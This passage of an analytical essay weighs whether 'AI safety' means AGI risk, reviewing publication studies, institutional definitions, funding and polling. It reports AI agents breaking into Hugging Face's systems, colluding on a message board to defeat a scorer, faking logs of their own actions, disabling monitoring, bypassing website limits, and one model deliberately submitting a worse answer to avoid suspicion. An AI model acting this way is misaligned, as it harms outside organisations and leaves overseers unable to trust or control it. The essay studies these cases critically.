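There is also evidence that researchers do not use "AI safety" to cover every harm. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only 3 described racial harm in the language of safety. This count was based on the wording of the abstracts, regardless of a paper's class, so the result does not follow from Silva's definitions, which put most work on social bias in the ethics class. Some of the 254 papers reported that safety measures meant to make language models less toxic had harmed speakers of African American English, but still described the harm as a matter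 of ethics.

### Who works with whom

"AI safety" may name a group of people rather than a topic, as the researchers Chen quoted in 2023 had suggested. If so, whether its members form a separate community would matter more than how few of their papers mention catastrophe. Roytburg and Miller tried to measure this separation using 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. They classed 2,874 as safety, 2,959 as ethics and 609 as mixed.

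Roytburg and Miller began with 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics. They included a paper if it matched at least one keyword and a language model then classified one of the two fields as its main topic. They scored each included paper by its keywords alone, dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by the total number it matched. A paper with only safety keywords scored 1, a paper with only ethics keywords scored 0, and anything in between was mixed. A paper whose only keywords were "jailbreaking" and "red teaming" would count as safety, but a single mention of "gender bias" would make it mixed.

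The safety list includes "existential risk", "power-seeking" and "shutdown problem", but also "testing", "validation" and "human feedback". Researchers could therefore belong to the safety side without having thought about AGI. "Explainability" is a safety keyword and "transparency" is an ethics keyword, although authors might use either word for the same work.

Silva compared the labels on the 4,317 papers that appeared in both studies and found that they largely matched for AI ethics but not for AI safety. Of the papers Roytburg and Miller had called ethics, Silva also classified 81% as ethics. Of the 1,882 they had called safety, Silva classified only 27% as safety, nearly a third as work on the reliability of ordinary systems, and about another third as general machine learning with no particular connection to safety.

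Roytburg and Miller's best-known finding is that 83.1% of collaborations occur within either the safety group or the ethics group. They describe these as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but in their own figures, 2,328 of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers (51%) were mixed.

The number of mixed authors is high partly because one mixed paper is enough to make someone a mixed author, even if their other nine are safety papers. The 51% figure therefore doesn't mean that half of these people divide their time between the two fields.

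It is less clear how Roytburg and Miller classified the mixed authors when they calculated the 83.1%. They also report that 73.5% of the collaborations involving a safety researcher were with another safety researcher, and that the figure for ethics was 68.2%. These three percentages are consistent only if everybody belongs to one of two groups. Out of every 1,000 collaborations, about 469 would be within safety, 362 within ethics and 169 between them, which leaves none for a third group.

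Roytburg and Miller also cannot have left out the mixed authors. By their definitions, someone who has written only safety papers cannot have collaborated with someone who has written only ethics papers, because their joint paper would have to be both a safety paper and an ethics paper. Each of the 169 collaborations between the groups must therefore involve a mixed author. Roytburg and Miller seem to have assigned each mixed author to one side, probably the side whose keywords that author used more, but they do not explain this.

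The 83.1% therefore means that people mostly write papers with others who lean the same way. Even this is partly a product of the method, because authors get their labels from their papers. Coauthors share at least one paper, so they tend to have similar labels. The statistical tests compare the real network with ones in which the labels or the links are random, which does not remove this effect.

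Another of their measurements makes the division look weaker still. Chains of at most five collaborations connect 23.6% of pairs of authors within safety, 15.0% of pairs within ethics, and 16.9% of pairs with one author from each field. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another. Still, 21.5% of the cross-field pairs would be connected if the labels were random, so there is some separation.

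So there are probably two communities, with more contact between them than the headline figure suggests. But this study counts people as part of the safety community if they use certain words, and some of the most common of those words have nothing to do with AGI.

### How organisations define the phrase

Organisations that count research papers tend to define AI safety broadly. CSET describes it as research to "identify, prevent, and mitigate unintended behavior in AI systems". CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, which publishes data on technology, defines it as getting systems to do what they are meant to do "with minimal adverse side effects". Both definitions apply equally to a faulty medical scanner and a superintelligence. The glossary of Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The AI Safety Paradox* (2026) includes algorithmic bias.

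Under a broad definition, AI safety is a very large field. Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles published between 2019 and 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation. These were 21% of the world total, so there were around 56,000 articles worldwide. Most of those cannot be about AGI, because even Silva's search of ten leading conferences found only 2,182 papers that met a definition based on highly capable systems.

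Organisations founded to prevent a catastrophe usually define their subject more narrowly. The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, says its mission is to reduce "societal-scale risks" from AI. The Future of Life Institute's definition is clearer because it uses the word "existential". On the forums where many people who fear extinction discuss their work, some posts reject the broad meaning outright, as *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* does.

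Companies use the word "safety" more loosely. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) studied 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it once. In 2024 the articles used "safe" or "safety" 687 times, "risk" 386 times and "ethics" 7 times. The article that used "ethics" most announced a new chief compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber had included the word. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only 7 of them mentioned ethics in the text.

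"Ethics" and related words were more common in OpenAI's research publications, where they appeared in 31 of 180. Two of the three papers that used them most had co-authors from outside the company. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety and alignment, and accuse it of "ethics washing", or using ethical language for the sake of its reputation.

The counts show which word OpenAI prefers, but not what the company means by it. They are also raw totals, so they rise when the company publishes more. Counts can also mislead when a word's meaning changes. In the study, "policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, when it usually meant the rule by which a learning machine chooses its next action. It later came to mean mostly company rules and government regulation.

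The meaning of "safety" at OpenAI also changed. In 2019 many of the phrases containing the word came from Safety Gym, a set of simulations in which software learns to move virtual robots around without accidents. By 2023 and 2024 the word appeared alongside risk, governance and committees, and by 2025 alongside checks and testing. OpenAI's "safety" includes danger from AGI but isn't limited to it. The essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* is tagged "Safety", and another article that uses the word is about protecting children.

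### How governments use it

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, is governments' most detailed account of the subject. Its second edition came out in February 2026. As Silva notes, it sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, a wider range than Silva's own definition allows. Loss of control is one of its eight topics. The four under malicious use are scams and other crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. The two malfunctions are unreliable systems and loss of control. The two systemic risks are damage to the labour market and to people's ability to think and decide for themselves.

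Roytburg and Miller complained in the first version of their paper that such reports had concentrated on technical control and existential risk and largely neglected bias and fairness. They cited the first edition, from January 2025, but that edition has sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Their complaint fits the 2026 edition better, which has no separate section on bias. Both editions deal only with general-purpose AI, so neither would cover the face-matching software that British police use, even if it flagged many innocent people.

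The British and American institutes, which no longer have "safety" in their names, also have remits that fall between the broad and catastrophic meanings. The British institute's research agenda covers cyberattacks, other crime, dangerous chemistry and biology, AI's influence on people, and systems that act on their own. It has tested whether models could copy themselves onto other computers, which would matter greatly if people lost control of one. The American centre has spent some of its time on international competition, and in 2025 it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on performance, cost and security. Both institutes deal with serious harms from the most capable models, not with every harm from AI. Many of these serious harms are possible without AGI, which is not the main subject of either institute's work.

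AI companies' use of "AI safety" comes closest to the catastrophic meaning in their commitments. Most of the leading companies have published a safety framework, which sets out how dangerous a model has to become before the company must take extra precautions. According to Silva, these frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most would not require a company to do anything if its model treated Black users worse than white ones. The two exceptions are the frameworks from the Canadian AI company Cohere and the chipmaker Nvidia, which lists "unlawful discrimination at scale" as a risk that an ethics committee has to review.

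A company might still deal with discrimination under another policy, or because the law requires it. But companies use the frameworks to say what would make them hold back a model for safety reasons, and they usually don't include discrimination.

### Research on mice, and what it is for

A defender of the reference claim could argue that experiments on today's models don't make AI safety about those models, just as experiments on mice don't make cancer research about mice. Researchers study today's models because AGI is not available, and some do so only because they expect AGI to arrive. For example, a researcher might study whether a chatbot hides its mistakes from users because she fears that a much more capable system would hide its plans.

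Such motives may not appear in print because, as Critch and Krueger noted, researchers tend to present this work in terms of smaller problems. Researchers who want a paper accepted have good reason to leave superintelligence out of it, since a conference reviewer can check whether a method makes a chatbot more honest but not whether it will help against a superintelligence in ten years.

The comparison with mice has limits. Cancer papers normally mention cancer, but more than a third of the safety abstracts in Silva's study mention no harm. Some of the people who wrote them were surely just curious about how neural networks work. Cancer researchers can also test a drug on patients to see whether results in mice carry over, while nobody can yet run the equivalent test on an AGI.

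If everybody became convinced tomorrow that AGI was impossible, people who study noisy data would carry on. Most of those who study whether models scheme against their developers would lose their main reason for doing so, but some would not, because companies would still want to know whether their software was deceiving customers. Interpretability would lose some funding and some of its most devoted researchers, but engineers would still need to find out why their models fail. By this standard, fear of AGI drives some of the work called AI safety, has little to do with much of it, and is one of several motives for the rest.

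The claim is therefore true of some speakers and false of others. It holds for people on the forums who use "AI safety" to mean preventing extinction, and for funders who pay for research because they are worried about advanced AI. It often holds in public debate too. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) observes that congressional hearings, opinion pieces and technology executives have increasingly presented AI safety as mainly a matter of extinction. She fears that this persuades the public that safeguards matter only in extreme situations, and makes lawmakers wary of what sounds like science fiction.

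The claim that "AI safety" is a euphemism for hypothetical dangers from AGI is false of most published research and of the governments' own report. It is only partly true of company frameworks, because they also cover dangers that could arise long before anyone builds an AGI, such as a terrorist using a model to make a pathogen. AI safety is booming at conferences, but most of that work is not about preventing human extinction or protecting loan applicants.

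## How much of the feared danger has been observed

The claim that the danger is hypothetical was easier to defend in 2023 than it is now. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, although nobody had told them to. The break-in was far less serious than human extinction, but it resembles behaviour that people who fear extinction had predicted.

### Grading the evidence

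Some of the feared behaviour has appeared in real use, where an AI system was doing somebody's work or affected people outside the laboratory. Some has appeared only in tests that researchers set up to find out what a model would do. The rest is an inference about systems more capable than today's.

A test can go wrong and affect outsiders, as OpenAI's did. The table lists such cases as real use because the victims were real, but they are weak evidence of how a model behaves with ordinary customers.

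| Danger | Grade | What people have seen | What they infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised action | Real use | Agents entering other organisations' systems and working around limits on websites | More capable agents will do the same with worse results |
| Deception | Mostly tests | Agents faking records of their own actions, and models doing harm in staged scenarios | A model could hide a harmful aim from its developers for months |
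| Loss of control | Brief lapses in real use, otherwise inferred | Hundreds of agents acting for days without their developer's knowledge | People could permanently lose the ability to stop an AI system |
| Extinction | Inferred | Nothing | All of it |

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. In each exercise, an agent had to break into a practice program through a particular flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI was not testing the agents on Hugging Face, which runs a platform where people share AI models and data.

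METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the exercises were accidentally impossible because nobody could break into the program through the specified flaw. Agents stuck on these exercises looked for ways to cheat, noticed one another's activity and set up a message board. About 1,200 agents used it, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

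Within about four hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the next few days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI had never set up.

About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked and secondarily to find answers. One agent had already been handing out hundreds of assignments on the message board, and others persuaded agents with little budget left to give up their own chance of passing so that the rest could learn something. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. According to METR, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task,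 but joined because they thought the research would be useful to many agents and were inclined to help their "peers".

The agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers and moved from there into other parts of its network. Hugging Face's investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 hostile actions over four and a half days. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know its agents were doing this. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, but OpenAI says they compromised more of its own systems after that date.

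METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the damage, so its report is much better evidence of why the agents acted as they did than of how much harm they caused. The evidence about their reasons is also limited. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they had AI models do much of the reading, though they describe those models as often unreliable. They also inferred motives from the agents' chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem, which does not always match what the model then does. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. It did not pay METR, but it gave METR about $400,000 worth of access to its models for the analysis.

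### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes much less dramatic cases, in which its model Claude took four kinds of unintended action. Claude ran commands on a server that had a basic flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that the owner had put behind a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites, and Anthropic briefed the White House.

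In most cases, Claude met a restriction partway through a task and worked around it instead of stopping, apparently just to finish the task. Anthropic judged the damage to be minimal. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) describes a case from July in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in a spam folder or its equivalent, so it probably misled nobody, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, and the police called the delay "unacceptable". *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

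Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the exercises were misconfigured and the models were attacking real targets. Anthropic considered these cases far less serious than some it had disclosed earlier. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents. It later searched about 481 million and found no others as serious.

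Claude behaved better on these occasions than OpenAI's agents did in July. It stuck to its exercises, never tried to work with other agents or hide what it had done, and sometimes tried to stop. When Anthropic altered a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged the greater risk of harm but still attacked. This weakens the charitable reading that Claude thought the whole thing was pretend.

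Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar experience with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, about one in five, and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and it was running without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general releases. The rate therefore describes a hacking exercise without those safeguards and should not be expected in ordinary use, such as help with a spreadsheet.

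### Whom the models deceived

Deception matters more to the catastrophic scenario than trespassing, because people cannot correct a fault they do not know about. At least a fifth of the agents whose transcripts METR examined showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. In 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, agents succeeded in making it look as if they had run a different command from the one they ran. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious trials, though it could not rule out having missed better ones.

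The agents meant these fakes for the automatic scorer. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". In one of the worst examples the investigators found, an agent proposed a malicious change to some software and gave it a misleading description. The agents also did not alter their chain of thought, although anybody reading it could have seen what they were doing.

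Deliberate deception of people is easier to find in staged tests. Anthropic put leading models into invented scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder, and some of the models took harmful actions. Nobody was in danger, and the company has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. Also in Anthropic's testing, a Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

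Some evidence also comes from real use. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An agent may disable monitoring just because it is in the way, without planning to deceive anybody, but the result is much the same for the people relying on that monitoring.

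### An experiment on reward-seeking

The July agents took extraordinary measures to get a passing score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether training can teach a model to seek a high score in this way. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems.

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's work and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that has learned to do what they want behaves the same as one that has learned to get high scores. To tell the two apart, researchers have to find out what a model does when it predicts that the grader will reward something the developers don't want.

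Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty, while the other's described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer finishing the task. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

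The documents had to say that the grader and the developers wanted different things. If a model learned only that the grader likes finished tasks, it might reasonably infer that the developers like them too, and finishing the task would not be evidence of disloyalty. The researchers used documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the instructions because a capable model might recognise such a statement as a test.

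A version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For a version from early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%.

Percentages understate this kind of change near 0% and 100%, where there is little room to move, so for their main comparisons Højmark and colleagues used log-odds. If *r* is the rate of a behaviour, its log-odds are

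ln(*r* / (1 − *r*))

On this scale, the gap between the two copies was about 0.7 early in training and 4.2 late. This means that the belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one.

The researchers repeated the experiment with preferences that have no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided more with the grader as training went on. Its choices among users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional European law, which should not depend on a wish for reward, changed comparatively little. The researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it correctly identified that party.

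The result does not apply to the o3 that customers used, because that model had safety training. It covers only programming tasks, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a model might behave differently elsewhere. They also cannot rule out that an unnoticed difference between the sets of documents made one party more persuasive. The documents seem to have made honesty more prominent in general, since both copies of the early version broke their promises less often after reading them. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either percentage alone.

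The experiment also cannot distinguish a model that seeks a high score for its own sake from one that seeks to avoid retraining in order to protect some other goal. This matters for the argument about catastrophe because only the second fits the scenario in which an AI behaves well until it no longer has to, although Højmark and colleagues think the first could also become dangerous if it tried to take over the process that scores it.

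### Why METR judged the risk low

People who study the danger for a living think today's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, even if models already behave like this. In an August 2026 report on its own models, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), gave as their best guess that the rating was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because they trusted Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples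 that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

Their review was fairly light. They relied on Anthropic's internal report and did no experiments of their own. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

This judgement rests on the limited abilities of current models, while the means of detecting misbehaviour remain in doubt, so it holds only until more capable models arrive. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) examined a different danger, that AI would speed up the development of more powerful AI. METR again thought that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In an accompanying assessment, METR estimated that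 Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Both sides can therefore cite METR. Critics can point out that independent reviewers found a low risk, and defenders can respond that the reason for this finding could soon stop being true.

### Misaligned models or careless companies

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the July attack, called it "a major warning shot" in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, and added that it might be the last one we get. Defenders of concern about catastrophe can say that they predicted such behavior. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that switches off its own vision to avoid seeing messes. Ten years later, agents tried to tamper with the program scoring them. Defenders had also predicted that AI systems would seek access and resources to achieve unrelated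 goals, and the agents broke into a company's systems to pass a test. On this reading, the concern is no longer entirely hypothetical, even if extinction still is.

Others think these are ordinary security failures. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos describes the attack as "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and thinks the basic security practices of the past three decades still decide the outcome. OpenAI gave its agents impossible exercises, failed to keep them apart and did not notice what they were doing. In Anthropic's hacking exercises, somebody left the internet connected. These mistakes have human causes and mostly familiar remedies. For example, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has built software that detects a model trying to escape from a test, blocks the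 attempt and alerts a person.

California's response fits this reading. On 16 November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that it had knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. Bonta calls the company a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that endangers or obstructs the community. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports the state's view that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security. A court could accept all of this without holding any view about superintelligence.

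OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. It says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident. The claim that other laboratories have the same problem is awkward for critics who blame one careless company. It is also awkward for OpenAI, because a fault shared by every laboratory's models is more worrying.

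The lawsuit also supports the critics only in part. Boone reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of developing models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". OpenAI can contest these allegations, but they show that a negligence claim can depend on the models being misaligned. If the models had reliably followed instructions, weak containment would have mattered much less.

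Both explanations can be right, because poor security explains how the agents got out and misalignment explains why they tried. An ordinary spreadsheet program could run for years under the same poor security and never attack anyone. Critics have a stronger argument when they point out that the worst incidents happened in hacking exercises, where developers had asked for aggressive behaviour and removed some protections. Claude's actions on government websites are harder to excuse in that way, but they did much less harm.

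### The steps that remain inference

Evidence for the early steps of an argument can make its conclusion much more probable but still unlikely. Someone who gave each of the defenders' four steps (capability, wrong goals, a bid for power and people's failure to stop it) a 10% chance would have put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01%. If the incidents made her certain about wrong goals, her estimate would rise tenfold, to 0.1%. She would still think a catastrophe very unlikely, but the increase would be enough to change her mind about the trillion-dollar precautions discussed earlier. However, the incidents do not justify certainty about wrong goals.

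The July agents could break into a technology company, but they never achieved their main aim of finding a general way to fool the scorer. Outplanning governments would be far harder. The inference would look stronger if agents began to carry out secret projects over months, adapting as people responded, and weaker if they kept failing at such projects while improving at short, well-defined tasks.

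Most of the wrong goals observed in models concern the task at hand. The claim that a model would keep a harmful goal from one task to the next, or pursue it when no grader was present, is an inference. Researchers could support it by finding a released model that pursued the same hidden goal across unrelated tasks. If they repeated the experiment of Højmark and colleagues on safety-trained models and found that beliefs about the grader no longer made a difference, that would weaken it. Good scores on ordinary alignment tests would not be enough to weaken it, because a model whose goal was to please its grader would also get them.

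The agents sought access to other people's computers, but they did so to pass an exercise. METR did not investigate whether they would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. An agent that kept its access after the task ended, or copied itself elsewhere to avoid being switched off, would be stronger evidence of a drive for power, provided nobody had set it up to do so. The case for such a drive would be weaker if capable agents had many chances to do these things, in situations they took to be real, and consistently did not.

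People stopped the attack on Hugging Face once they knew about it. OpenAI had not noticed the agents, which is a failure of oversight, but the agents did not withstand a determined effort to remove them. The fear of permanent loss of control would be supported if developers knew what an agent was doing and could not stop it for weeks. It would be less plausible if monitors kept catching deliberately planted misbehaviour as models became more capable.

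No observed incident supports the last step, from loss of control to extinction. An AI that nobody could switch off might still lack the means to kill everyone, or any reason to do something that would. This step would be more credible if there were evidence that AI systems could design, make and release a weapon without human help, or if they controlled the factories and power stations they depend on. Evidence that such projects always need the cooperation of many people would make it less credible.

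## Whether attention to catastrophe takes attention from present harms

Critics also object that time and money spent on a feared catastrophe may be unavailable to help people whom AI is harming now. Researchers call this the distraction hypothesis. The objection does not depend on how likely extinction is.

The question came up again in September 2026, when Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk joined calls to slow the development of AI because it might threaten humanity's existence. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, wrote that whatever the executives believed, such talk was "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. Ball (2026) made a similar complaint the same day in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*.

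The hypothesis can concern what the public worries about, where money and researchers' time go, or what lawmakers and officials do. Evidence about one of these is of little use for judging the others. For example, a voter can worry about both deepfakes and extinction, but a regulator with 40 inspectors has fewer available for one problem when it assigns some to the other.

Lennard found the timing suspicious, because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing when the executives spoke. But it had grown during three years of public warnings about extinction, and it did not fade after September. On 3 November, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them, as Political Wire (2026) reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The warnings did not prevent this opposition, though it might have been stronger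 without them.

### What the public worries about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about public concern directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Studies 1 and 3 took place in the United States, and Study 2 was split equally between the United States and Britain.

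One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

Participants in Study 1 rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that people might be confusing an outcome's likelihood with its impact, so they asked about the two separately in Study 2, and about capability, likelihood and impact in Study 3.

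The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. If the distraction hypothesis were true of public opinion, the same headlines should have lowered concern about immediate harms. The table shows their effect on ratings of those harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Study 3 |
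|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 in Study 1 (adjusted P below 0.01) | +0.12 (adjusted P = 0.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 in Study 2 (adjusted P = 0.37) | +0.07 (adjusted P = 0.71) |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 in Study 2 (adjusted P = 0.051) | +0.11 (adjusted P = 0.67) |

A P-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by chance if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses. At the usual threshold of 0.05, three or four would pass by luck even if all 69 were false.

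Only the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 looks like distraction. Its p-value of 0.051 was just above the 0.05 threshold, which is not a good reason to ignore it. A better reason to doubt it is that it did not recur in Study 3, which had 4,800 participants instead of 3,000 and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one per category. The published figures for Study 3 imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the real effect was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4. That range allows for a small distraction effect, but not one as large as in Study 2. The two results differ by more than would usually happen by chance, so the difference in method or the British participants may have mattered.

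In Study 3, people in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes concluded that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones, which is a more cautious claim than the paper's title.

The caution is sensible, because five headlines are very different from years of news coverage. The questionnaire also reminded everyone of the immediate harms by asking about them. In a newspaper, a story about extinction may replace one about a man police arrested because of a false face match, so readers never hear of him. Participants could also rate every danger as serious, whereas editors have limited space on the front page. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, likewise accept the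 result for individual opinion but consider the effects on agenda-setting, funding and regulators' attention an open question.

The study prompted one prominent sceptic, Arvind Narayanan, to say publicly that he had been wrong. Narayanan, who thinks estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, said he had given up the distraction argument more than a year earlier. He didn't think it had proved true of the coalitions that influence policy either. In his view, campaigners for AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other since 2023, although they were generally unwilling to work together.

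Extinction may also interest too few people to draw much attention from present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk mobilised people least in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children mobilised them most. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 statement on extinction and the Bletchley summit. They rose only in late August 2025, when newspapers were reporting suicides linked to chatbots. This evidence predates the surge of interest in September 2026, so messages about extinction may be more effective now.

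Trippenbach and colleagues come mainly from advocacy groups and want to reduce the risk of extinction. They recommend campaigning on jobs, relationships and mental health to create public demand for rules that would also reduce larger risks. A parent might join such a campaign to protect a teenager from a chatbot without knowing that its organisers also hope to prevent extinction. This is close to what critics mean when they call "AI safety" a euphemism, except that here a present harm stands in for the feared one. Trippenbach and colleagues discussed the strategy in public, as Muehlhauser did in 2014.

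### Where the money and researchers go

Charities give far more to prevent an AI catastrophe than they used to. The figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million in 2025 and $1 billion in 2026. The totals are rough because many of the figures are guesses and some money is counted twice, where one funder gave it to another. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, not just those from AI, and the OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million comes from a programme that includes AI's effects on young people.

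For comparison, the MacArthur Foundation and nine other foundations promised $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year, in October 2025 for Humanity AI, a programme covering democracy, education, culture, labour and security. The MacArthur Foundation announced its first $18 million in grants in May 2026.

This comparison exaggerates the gap because it covers the main funders of one field but only one programme in the other. The ten foundations make other grants, and universities and governments also pay for research on discrimination. Still, AI ethics researchers who say that work on catastrophe gets more charitable money are probably right.

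A funding gap amounts to displacement only if the money would otherwise have been spent on present harms from AI. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient funds, and the organisation grew partly out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator best known for recommending cheap ways to save lives in poor countries. If its donors stopped believing in the danger of an AI catastrophe, they would be more likely to fund mosquito nets than audits of hiring software.

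Early grants from funders of AI ethics are also evidence against displacement. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the statement on extinction, Ford gave the group another $1.33 million over three years. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on people. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so these decisions may not show much about the effect of the warnings. But Humanity AI came two years later, when the foundations had had enough time to change their priorities.

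Displacement is more plausible in researchers' careers, since a student who writes a thesis on deceptive models cannot also write one on biased lending. O’Sullivan argues that young researchers see where the money and prestige are and choose to work on superintelligence rather than present harms. This probably happens to some of them, but he gives no figures.

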